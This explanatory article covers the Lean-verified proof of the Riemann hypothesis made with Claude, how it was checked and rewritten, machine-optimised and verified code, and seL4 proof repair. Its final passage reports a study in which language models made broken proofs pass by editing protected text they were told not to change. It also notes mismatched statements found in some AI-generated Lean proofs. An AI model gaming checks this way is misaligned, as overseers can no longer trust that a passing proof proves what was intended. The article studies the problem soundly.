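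Alpöge says that he chose the general approach but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he has limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). The proof relies on automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions that number theorists use to study primes and equations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he based his account of Claude's part of the argument on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He told readers to check the Lean code if they had any doubts.

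Appel and Haken could explain the plan of their proof, and Hales could explain the plan of his, even though neither proof could be checked by hand. Alpöge can't yet explain the plan of the central part of his proof.

Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible". Readers who suspected a commercial motive could check the result themselves, because he had released everything they needed to do so.

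### How the Lean community checked the proof

On 21 November, the Lean FRO, which maintains Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, endorsed a joint statement of "full confidence" in the proof, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checks covered whether the formal statement was right, whether the library compiled, whether the code proved that statement, and whether the proof was valid. Dozens of people rebuilt the library without errors and got the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*.

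The formal statement needed the most human judgement, but people had already written one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The exception for 1 is a technicality. The true ζ is infinite there, but Mathlib's version has a value because functions in Lean need one everywhere. Since the statement was in the library before the proof existed, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

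A sceptic has to understand only the definitions that the final statement uses, such as those of ζ and the complex numbers, which are all in Mathlib. The 17 million lines introduce many more definitions, but a mistake in one of those can't change the meaning of the final theorem. If it made a step of the proof invalid, the kernel would reject that step.

MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his own checks. All 175,187 files compiled. He compared five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and versions of the generalised one, with their intended statements. He also confirmed that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis. These checks were worthwhile because people had recently found nonstandard assumptions or mismatched statements in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to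 udělal znovu*.

Several checkers then examined an exported copy of the proof, a file of plain data that cannot run any code from the original library. This blocks the kind of attack Adams had described in his audit of Flyspeck, where he showed that a project's own code could make HOL Light accept a false lemma. In Sutherland's tests, a checker called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another called con-leche did so in just over three. Con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

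Sutherland also used lean4lean. It accepted every file, although five first hit a limit on the number of computation steps and passed only after he raised the limit. This result adds less than the others because lean4lean derives from the official kernel.

The joint statement lists the official kernel among the checkers used. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland's own run of the full export through that kernel was still in progress, as was a check of the process from start to finish. By the end of the month people had raised minor points about terminology and technical details, but Root.cz reports that nobody had documented a serious error.

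### What could still be wrong

Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but there are two other possibilities.

Mathlib's definition of ζ is unlikely to be wrong, because Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved many known results about ζ and related functions, and used them to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. More recently, Sutherland tested whether Alpöge's proof could be used to derive a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and Root.cz reports that people have verified some of its consequences for the distribution of primes. A formal theorem about the number of primes below *x* need not mention ζ, so a sceptic can judge what it means without trusting Mathlib's definition. Gonthier similarly restated the four-colour theorem in terms of ordinary regions of the plane.

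The other possibility is an inconsistency in Lean's logic, which would let correctly written checkers accept false theorems. The formal proofs about con-leche and con-ron address this concern but cannot remove it completely. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so these proofs must assume something that Lean's logic cannot prove. An inconsistency in Lean's logic would affect far more of mathematics than the Riemann hypothesis.

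Readers can also overestimate what the result covers. The generalised theorems apply to Dirichlet L-functions, and there are many other L-functions. Alpöge expects his method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family, but says this will take more time. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to functions attached to certain other number systems. An independent check the next day found that its Lean code compiles but uses three additional axioms, which stand in for published theorems. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, a step that Alpöge's original proof did not need.

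### Why rewriting succeeded where trimming failed

Volunteers set up a project called rh-trim to check, map and shrink the proof. ITHome reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the whole, but when the volunteers used automatic tools to remove everything that the main theorems never use, they could cut only about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled.

The two figures are compatible because most of the other 93% builds tools that the final argument needs. Many of these tools belong to well-established theories that nobody had yet formalised in Mathlib. An automatic trimmer can delete a lemma only if nothing else cites it, and it leaves the remaining proofs unchanged.

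To see why this saves so little, suppose that a proof uses the fact that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even. One file proves that the product of any *k* consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 1 × 2 × … × *k*. A second file takes the case *k* = 2, and a third applies it to *n*(*n* + 1). A trimmer must keep all three files, since each depends on the one before. Anyone who sees them together can replace them with the remark that either *n* or *n* + 1 is even.

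On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published two rewritten versions that he, his colleagues and Claude had made.

| Version | Files | Lines of code | Total lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | about 15 million | about 17.4 million |
| Readable | 801 | about 300,000 | about 477,000 |
| Compact | 792 | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

The total includes comments and blank lines. ITHome's headline figure, a 99.56% reduction, comes from comparing the total for the original with only the code in the compact version. Comparing the two totals gives a reduction of about 99.35%, or a factor of more than 150.

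Sernau outlined his method but said that he couldn't reveal much about it. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then packed the result into definitions again. This let him combine steps that had been in different files, as in the example above. Other parts needed completely new arguments. For instance, the new versions avoid the original's material on Vandiver's conjecture, an old question about the number systems that mathematicians developed to study Fermat's last theorem. No trimmer could have replaced that material, because finding a replacement is a mathematical problem.

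Judging by the sizes, much of the waste seems to have been inside code that the proof used. If the 6.6% refers to lines, the final argument alone took more than a million lines. The compact version proves the same five theorems, including all the tools that Mathlib lacks, in about a tenth as many lines.

Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation for the new versions, while people gave it directions and suggestions. Rewriting a prose proof this way would be risky because a mistake might go unnoticed, but Sernau's team could test the result with the same checks as the original. The result has no unfinished steps, depends only on the three standard axioms, and passed nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished his own check of the compact version on 26 November and that the tools found no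 errors. Sutherland's checks also went well.

The original takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while an ordinary 12-core machine that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib can build the new versions in one or two hours. Alpöge released the original without a licence, but Sernau chose one that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the new code.

A developer called jychang commented that they had already rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. If so, people outside Anthropic could have shortened the proof without Claude, though perhaps more slowly.

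The readable version has about four times as much code as the compact one, not counting its comments and reading guides. Its authors evidently thought readers needed more intermediate steps. They also state that no mathematician has read the whole proof and that no paper accompanies it.

### The main idea, as far as anyone has explained it

Alpöge modeled his approach on a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. It deals with a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, about equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + 1 in which *x* and *y* are remainders on division by a prime *p*. One expects about *p* solutions. For *p* = 7 there are 11, so the difference is 4. By the theorem, the difference for this equation is never more than 2√*p*, which is about 5.3 when *p* = 7. The square root plays the same role as √*x* in the estimate for primes.

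Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each value of *x* that gives a solution. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every relevant *x* is a zero of multiplicity at least *m*, there are at most *D*/*m* of them. The skill is in making *m* large and *D* small without making the polynomial zero everywhere. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros had high multiplicity, but there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number.

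Divisibility can do a similar job. Suppose that a whole number *N*, which is not zero, is divisible by *pᵐ* for every prime *p* on some list. Then *N* must be at least as large as the product of all these powers. Taking logarithms gives

*m* × (the sum of log *p* over the list) ≤ log |*N*|.

So if *m* is large and *N* is fairly small, the sum over the primes can't be large.

This inequality is far simpler than anything in the actual proof, but Root.cz describes the same conflict between divisibility and size as one of the proof's central ideas. Its account comes from Rubinstein, who has broken the argument into 15 steps. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and uses them to derive estimates connected with the exponent 1/2. The construction links the primes to elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation), to a special symmetry of some of these curves called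 complex multiplication, and to theta functions.

In Alpöge's account, the proof uses a long chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another with a different kind of symmetry. Bounding a sum over primes of size about *X* takes a chain of about √*X* lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length and expects the step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also says he doesn't fully understand this part, so his description of it is provisional.

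It's too early to tell how new the proof's ideas are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the problem. His first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it works quite differently, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

### The guides and their gaps

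Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. The second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a central step still depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. These gaps in the explanation give no reason to doubt the Lean proof, but a reader can't yet follow the argument from beginning to end.

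Two longer expositions attempt to reconstruct the whole proof, one of 1,687 pages published by the rh-lean-roadmap project and one of 1,155 pages prepared by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Both let readers follow the argument step by step and connect it with the Lean code. AI systems did much of the writing, and by the end of November nobody had completed an independent human review of either.

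Until somebody does, these texts have the same weakness as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper: Lean has checked the code but not the prose. The links to the Lean text should make any mismatches easier to find, but a reviewer still has to look for them across more than a thousand pages.

The reviewer would also need to know a great deal of mathematics. Terence Tao thinks the proof uses the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that links distant parts of mathematics. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio said it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. This is discouraging for a single reader, but it means specialists already understand many of the ingredients. They may be able to divide the work, though someone will still have to explain how the parts fit together.

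In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London estimates that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to a readable text of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler, "likely immediately". OpenAI's 49-page paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is an encouraging precedent, because within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he could summarise its argument in half a page. But Radziwiłł had a paper to start from, though he found it badly written, and its argument may have been much simpler than that of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

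### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, published a rival proof on his blog, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Masullo also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Vakil says that no AI was involved. Masullo had shown the work to other mathematicians months earlier, and Brian Conrad had spent months examining it.

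Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that Alpöge's announcement prompted Masullo to release his unfinished manuscript, which still had gaps in its logic. In late November, many experts were waiting to give an opinion, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. Lean users had begun to discuss how to formalise the new attempt.

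Masullo can explain his argument to colleagues, but unlike Claude's proof, it has not been confirmed to be complete. If he fills the gaps, mathematicians will have a human explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they may still not know how Claude's proof works.

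## Machine-optimised code, from short assembly routines to verified cryptography

Nobody can yet follow the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, partly because it is so long, but even a program of four instructions can be hard to follow. Since 1987 programmers have used computers to search for very short or very fast routines, and have checked the results by methods ranging from trying a few thousand inputs to formal proof.

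### Massalin's four instructions

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. In 1987 an ordinary compiler turned it into nine machine instructions, and clever programmers could manage with six, according to Massalin's *Superoptimizer*. Massalin, of Columbia University, had written a program, also called the superoptimizer, that found a version with four:

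```
add.l  d0,d0
subx.l d1,d1
negx.l d0
addx.l d1,d1
```

The input starts in `d0` and the answer ends up in `d1`, both of which are registers, small stores inside the processor. The processor also has a carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction went past the end of the register. The first instruction doubles `d0`. The second subtracts both `d1` and the carry from `d1`. The third replaces `d0` with zero minus `d0` minus the carry, and the last doubles `d1` and adds the carry.

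| After | Input 5 | Input 0 | Input −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

Doubling a negative number pushes its sign bit into the carry. The second instruction subtracts both `d1` and the carry from `d1`, which leaves −1 for a negative input and 0 otherwise, whatever `d1` held before. Subtracting a nonzero number from zero always needs a borrow, so after the third instruction the carry is 1 unless the input was zero. The last instruction combines the two results.

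This explanation, from Massalin, skips one case. Doubling −2,147,483,648, the most negative number that fits in the register, leaves `d0` at zero, as if the input had been zero. The answer is still right because the carry left over from the second instruction forces a borrow in the third. So someone can follow the explanation and still miss one reason why the routine works.

Massalin's superoptimizer tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. An early version used logic to compare each candidate with the original program, but it checked only about 40 programs a second, too few to get beyond three instructions. Massalin then switched to running tests, which raised the speed to 50,000 programs a second. For the sign function, the test inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1024 to 1024. A sequence that passes such tests may still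 be wrong (Cox 2008, *Superoptimizer*), so Massalin inspected the sequences that passed by hand, and had not yet found a wrong one. This method is practical for about a dozen instructions.

Massalin thought these routines were best used in small sections of a program, "while retaining the overall logical flow that makes a program maintainable". Some of the tricks also recur, so a programmer who has learnt one can recognise it elsewhere. For example, the first two instructions above extract the sign of a number, and they reappear in the routine for absolute values. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, used the technique in an ordinary compiler.

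### STOKE and random search

Massalin's program needed several hours to reach 12 instructions, and each extra instruction multiplies the work. In *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken gave up the guarantee of finding the shortest program. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a sequence of instructions, such as swapping two of them or replacing one. It scores each new version by running it on 32 test inputs and counting the wrong bits in the output. It keeps any change that lowers the score, and sometimes keeps one that raises it so that the search can leave a dead end.

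Counting wrong bits gives partial credit, which can steer the search toward bad programs. For example, when the task is to round a number up to the next power of two, every correct answer contains a single 1 in binary. A program that always returns zero therefore gets only one bit wrong on each test.

When STOKE started from compiled code, it rarely did better than a good compiler. To reach the kind of code that experts write, it would have had to build a new algorithm alongside the old one, making the code slower until it could delete the old one. Schkufza and colleagues therefore added a phase that starts from random instructions and ignores speed until it finds correct code.

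STOKE found a new version of a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It computes the product with a single processor instruction, whereas the version from gcc, a standard compiler, uses four multiplications and then combines the results. The whole routine has 11 instructions, runs 1.6 times as fast as gcc's version and is slightly faster than the one that experts had written by hand.

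One of the 11 is `mov edx, edx`, which copies a register onto itself. This also clears the upper half of the full 64-bit register. The routine depends on that side effect, so removing the instruction would break the code. By contrast, the symbols that seemed to do nothing in AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions really did nothing.

Once a candidate passes the tests, a theorem prover looks for a starting state from which the old and new programs give different results. If it finds one, that state becomes another test. If none exists, the programs are equivalent. STOKE can run almost 500,000 tests a second but fewer than 100 of these checks, so it saves the checks for promising candidates.

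The proofs involve two simplifications. The first treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function, so the prover can use only the fact that equal inputs give equal outputs. This can't make it accept a wrong program, since whatever holds for every function holds for multiplication. But Schkufza and colleagues report that the prover matched one multiplication with four, and it is unclear how it could do so with only that fact. The second simplification assumes that programs refer to the stack, an area of memory for temporary values, only in one simple way. A proof might not apply to a program that broke this rule.

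### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Programs usually sort a long list by splitting it into short pieces, so routines for three, four or five items run constantly. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, estimate that those in a popular C++ library run trillions of times a day. Their system at Google DeepMind, AlphaDev, searched for better routines with the game-playing method that AlphaProof later used for theorems. Each move adds one assembly instruction, and the reward depends on how many test lists the program sorts correctly and on how short or fast it is.

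| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Best human version |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

Mankowitz and colleagues could explain the main savings. A standard routine for three items *A*, *B* and *C* first puts *B* and *C* in order. When it later computes the smallest of all three, *B* is already known to be no larger than *C*, so taking the smaller of *A* and *B* is enough, which saves an instruction. The routine for up to four items also follows a simple plan. If there are more than two items, it sorts the first three at once, then inserts the fourth if there is one. The human version first checked the length and then called a separate routine for that length.

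These ideas are easy to state but hard to see in the assembly code, which doesn't record that *B* is no larger than *C*. The reader has to work that out from earlier instructions.

The researchers also tried STOKE's kind of random search on the same task. Starting from nothing, it searched as many as 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. But when it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the routines for exactly three, four and five items.

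### How many tests are enough to check a sort

A sorting routine of this type only compares and moves numbers, so it handles 3, 1, 2 the same way as 900, 7, 50. Three items have only 13 possible orderings, counting ties, and a routine that sorts all 13 sorts every possible input. Testing all 13 therefore amounts to a proof that the routine sorts correctly, provided that this argument about orderings is sound.

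The number of patterns grows to 4,683 for six items and 47,293 for seven. For these longer routines, Mankowitz and colleagues tested only lists of 0s and 1s, of which there are 64 for six items and 128 for seven. They justified this with a version of a classic theorem about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that compare two items and swap them if necessary. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) argue that the classic theorem does not cover code in which comparing and moving are separate instructions.

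A few comparisons and conditional moves, added to a correct sorting routine for three items, can overwrite the largest item with the middle one whenever all three differ. The new routine turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 2, but it passes every test with 0s and 1s, because three such digits can never all differ. Tests with 0s and 1s can therefore be sufficient only for programs of a restricted form, and somebody has to confirm that a given program has that form.

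Ullrich and Hack's own tests seem to have a gap too. Ullrich and Hack run a routine on every order of *n* different numbers and conclude that it works on all inputs. But a program might save the smaller of two numbers with one instruction that acts if the first is smaller and another that acts if the first is larger. If the two are equal, neither instruction acts, and the program uses whatever was already in the register. Such a program could sort 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly but fail on 2, 2.

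AlphaDev also produced a routine for decoding numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data. It ran about three times as fast as the human version. The routine's output depends on the exact bits of its input, which can be five bytes long, so no short list of patterns covers every case. The researchers tested it on a sample of 80 inputs chosen to represent common uses.

### What the C++ library gained

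The team translated AlphaDev's routines for exactly three, four and five items into C++, and after a review the translations went into the standard library of LLVM, a widely used set of compilers. Maintainers therefore read C++ rather than AlphaDev's assembly. But the library's users run the machine code that their own compiler produces from the C++, so the exhaustive tests of AlphaDev's assembly don't automatically cover that code.

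Mankowitz and colleagues report sorting speed gains of up to 70% on five items and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000. Their detailed benchmarks are more mixed, with sorting 262,144 decimal numbers becoming 1.2% slower on one Intel processor.

Most of the gain on short lists probably came from removing branches rather than from AlphaDev's new tricks. Branches are points where the processor has to guess which instruction comes next, and it loses time when it guesses wrong. The old library code contained them, and the new code has none. For four items, AlphaDev saved no instructions compared with the best human version, yet the library's time fell by between 57% and 75%. People already knew how to write sorting code without branches, and the human-written benchmarks AlphaDev was compared with were examples of it.

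Mankowitz and colleagues had claimed that a brute-force search proved AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine for sorting three items to be the shortest possible, but *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented one routine with 14 instructions and another with 15. The shorter one uses a loop. The 15-instruction routine compares all three pairs, combines the results into a single number and uses that number to look up each item's place in a table. The brute-force search presumably covered only the few kinds of instruction that AlphaDev could use. If so, it proved a narrower claim than the one Mankowitz and colleagues made.

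Neri also wrote a straightforward version in C, which he thinks somebody had very likely written before. It compiles to 18 instructions, but in his benchmarks AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine took between 6% and 29% longer. A shorter routine can be slower because modern processors can run several instructions at once.

Ullrich and Hack then searched for sorting routines on an ordinary notebook computer and found them about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev had. For three items, they listed all the shortest routines of AlphaDev's type and ran each one to find the fastest. For four items, they showed that no routine with 19 instructions works, so their best routine, with 20, is as short as possible. Adding the eight instructions that load and store the numbers, which they don't count, gives a minimum of 28, which AlphaDev and the human experts had both already reached. The possible gap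 in their tests doesn't weaken this result, because a correct shorter program would pass even an incomplete test. Mimicry AI's *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* claims still faster routines for four items, using instructions that process several numbers at once, but the figures are the company's own.

### Fiat Cryptography and CryptOpt

Encryption code spends much of its time multiplying very large numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Proof is more useful here than in most software because there are far too many inputs to test them all, and a rare wrong answer could help an attacker.

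A small example shows why the fast code looks different from its specification. Suppose the task is to multiply 45 by 67 and find the remainder on division by the prime 97. The product is 3015, or 30 × 100 + 15. Since 100 leaves remainder 3, one can replace 30 × 100 with 30 × 3 and get 105. Subtracting 97 then gives the answer, 8, without any division. Real encryption code uses primes chosen to allow the same kind of shortcut, but its numbers take up several registers, so it must also carry digits correctly from one register to the next.

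Fiat Cryptography generates such code in Rocq, together with a proof that the code does the intended arithmetic. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) outlines the process. The software starts with a general description of the arithmetic and specialises it to one prime. It then works out how large each intermediate result can get and chooses a suitable integer size. In the example, no intermediate result after the replacement can exceed 99 × 3 + 99 = 396, so three digits are enough. Finally, the software prints the routine as C or assembly. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), Fiat Cryptography's routines have replaced several unverified ones in BoringSSL, Google's encryption library.

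CryptOpt searches randomly for faster assembly, much as STOKE does, then proves that the new code is equivalent to what Fiat Cryptography produced. *Formalization of security* reports that combining Fiat Cryptography with this kind of search made its code even faster on P-256, a standard elliptic curve.

A proof of equivalence can be much easier to find than an explanation. Consider a program that takes four numbers and returns *ac* − *bd* and *ad* + *bc*. Written that way, it needs four multiplications. Another program computes

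*s* = *c*(*a* + *b*),  *t* = *a*(*d* − *c*),  *u* = *b*(*c* + *d*)

and returns *s* − *u* and *s* + *t*. It needs only three multiplications, but few readers would guess its purpose. A checker can run both programs on letters instead of numbers and expand the results. The term *bc* cancels in *s* − *u*, leaving *ac* − *bd*, and *ac* cancels in *s* + *t*, leaving *ad* + *bc*. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone thought of *s*, *t* and *u*.

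As with Lean's tactics, users have to trust only the checker, which here is itself formally verified. STOKE's users have to trust its theorem prover and the software that translates instructions into formulas. In both systems, the proof covers a routine's results but not, for example, its running time.

### SLOTHY and the readable source

*Fast and Clean* (Abdulrahman, Becker and colleagues, 2023) presents SLOTHY, a tool that leaves programmers more control. The programmer writes clear assembly code, choosing every instruction but using names in place of registers. SLOTHY then assigns the registers and finds a fast order for the instructions.

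Suppose the programmer's code loads *x* from memory, doubles it, then loads *y* and doubles that. Loading is slow, so the processor waits twice. SLOTHY can move the second load up, so that *y* is loading while the processor waits for *x*. It can also overlap successive rounds of a loop. Abdulrahman and colleagues call code "inscrutable" after such changes to hundreds of instructions, but the programmer still has the clear version. They report that SLOTHY's code matched or beat earlier code in every case they tried, including routines for two new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

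Readers of *Fast and Clean* can check the optimised code with the tests that come with it. These tests can only sample the possible inputs, so they are weaker evidence than CryptOpt's proof. SLOTHY also makes much smaller changes, since it doesn't invent a new calculation. An error would have to come from something like moving an instruction ahead of the one that produces a value it needs.

| System | How people checked the output | What a maintainer reads |
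|---|---|---|
| Massalin's superoptimizer | Sampled, then inspected by hand | The routine itself |
| STOKE | Proved equivalent, with simplifying assumptions | The original program |
| AlphaDev, sorts of 3 to 5 items | Exhaustively tested as assembly | A C++ translation |
| AlphaDev, number decoding | Sampled | The routine itself |
| Fiat Cryptography with CryptOpt | Proved | The description of the arithmetic |
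| SLOTHY | Sampled | The clear assembly |

Most programmers never read the machine code that a compiler produces, and with Fiat Cryptography and SLOTHY, maintainers don't need to read the optimised assembly either. To change the program, they edit the readable source and run the tool again. They need the proof to be sure that the fast version computes what the source describes.

An opaque proof is a bigger problem for mathematicians than opaque code is for a maintainer, because many mathematicians want to know why the theorem is true. A maintainer mainly needs to know what the code computes, and doesn't have to understand why the fast version works.

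### AlphaEvolve and AI-written kernels

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) writes code in ordinary programming languages. The user supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, software that scores each attempt. Language models then propose changes to the program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system compiles and scores the new versions and keeps only correct, high-scoring ones to modify further. The system also tries to keep programs that differ in, for example, length and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design.

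According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), people have used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres, design circuits and speed up kernels, the small routines that do most of a program's heavy calculation. The main alternative for scheduling is to train a neural network to make each decision. A network can work well, but an engineer who wants to know why it put a job on a particular machine can examine only its numerical weights. AlphaEvolve instead produces a rule written in code, so the engineer can trace the decision and correct or remove the rule.

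That advantage depends on the code staying reasonably short and clear, which an evaluator that measures only speed does not reward. Clarity matters less when the program's output can be checked on its own. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for mathematical constructions. Mathematicians can check a construction without reading the program that found it.

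People need to know that a kernel's code is correct, but running it on test inputs only samples its behaviour. The evaluator also has to capture what the user wants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Writing a specification poses the same difficulty, except that an evaluator usually checks a limited number of cases. Newer systems give the models more freedom. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), for example, agents design and run their own experiments.

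An evaluator could include a proof of equivalence to a readable reference program. The encryption kernels are good candidates because they do exact arithmetic with whole numbers. Loops make such proofs harder, and STOKE avoids loops entirely. Kernels for neural networks pose a further problem because they use rounded decimal numbers. In the usual format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A fast kernel often changes the order of additions, so its results won't exactly match the reference. Before anyone can prove such a kernel correct, they have to decide how large a difference to allow.

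## The seL4 kernel, Mathlib and the cost of changing verified work

Fiat Cryptography's generator produces new code and a new proof together, but most verified software has no such generator. When people change the code to suit different hardware or meet new user needs, somebody also has to change the proof. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, recorded how much work this took.

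### What it took to verify seL4

An operating system's kernel controls memory and decides which programs run. (It is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof, finished in 2009, covers 7,500 of the lines of C, with roughly 27 lines of proof per line of code. It is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages, and nobody on the team could keep all of it in their head.

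Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Eleven of those 20 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into research, tools and libraries. The team thought a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

The proof shows that the C code never does anything that the specification doesn't allow. Suppose the specification represents waiting threads as a set (a thread is a running program or part of one), while the code stores them in a linked list, where each entry points to the next and the previous one. The proof defines what it means for the list to represent the set, then shows that each operation, such as removing a thread, keeps the two in agreement. That second step works only if the forward and backward pointers match. A condition like this, which has to hold before and after every operation, is called an invariant. The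 team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the work in the larger of the proof's two stages.

### How a small change broke the proof

The team changed the kernel several times during the project and noted what each change cost.

| Change | Size of the code change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Roughly in proportion to the change |
| A call that combines several existing calls | One day's work | Less than a person-week |
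| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months' work | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last change, which added reply capabilities, was small but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. A capability is a token that lets a program use something the kernel controls, such as a block of memory. When one program sends another a request, a reply capability lets the receiver answer it once. The kernel creates the reply capability when the request arrives and deletes it after the receiver answers.

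Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only in a few controlled places, and the proof relied on this. The team now had to show that creation and deletion were safe in many more places. The necessary conditions were false in some of them, so the team wrote special proofs or changed an invariant and proved it again for the whole kernel. One invariant in the finished proof is that if a reply capability for a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply. Anyone who adds an operation that wakes a thread must therefore show that no reply capability for that thread remains, even if the operation has nothing to do with messages.

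Verification also saves some maintenance. According to the seL4 website, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, so the maintainers haven't had to fix any. They have also extended the proof, which in 2009 assumed that the C compiler was correct. The later version, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, covers the compiled binary.

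### Proof repair

Proof repair means changing a proof so that the checker accepts it again after a change to the code, the definitions or a library. Sometimes the theorem is still true and only the script fails, perhaps because someone renamed a lemma. At other times, as with reply capabilities, something the proof relied on is now false and somebody has to find a replacement.

Language models can often help with failed scripts, but they struggle with a project's own conventions. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from seL4, where two models recognised the context of a proof but couldn't correctly use `wp`, a tactic that the project relies on. Its method adds software that corrects the model's steps and discards dead ends.

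A model that can edit the whole file can also make a proof pass by changing what it proves. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) gave language models twelve broken Isabelle proofs and marked the text that the models were not allowed to change. They tried five ways of working, three times on each proof, for 180 runs. Isabelle accepted the result in 144 runs, but in six of these the model had altered protected text. When the model could edit only the body of the proof, it made the repair in 29 of 36 runs without any violations, compared with 31 of 36 when it could edit the whole file. Twelve proofs are a small sample, but the restriction seems to reduce successful repairs only slightly.

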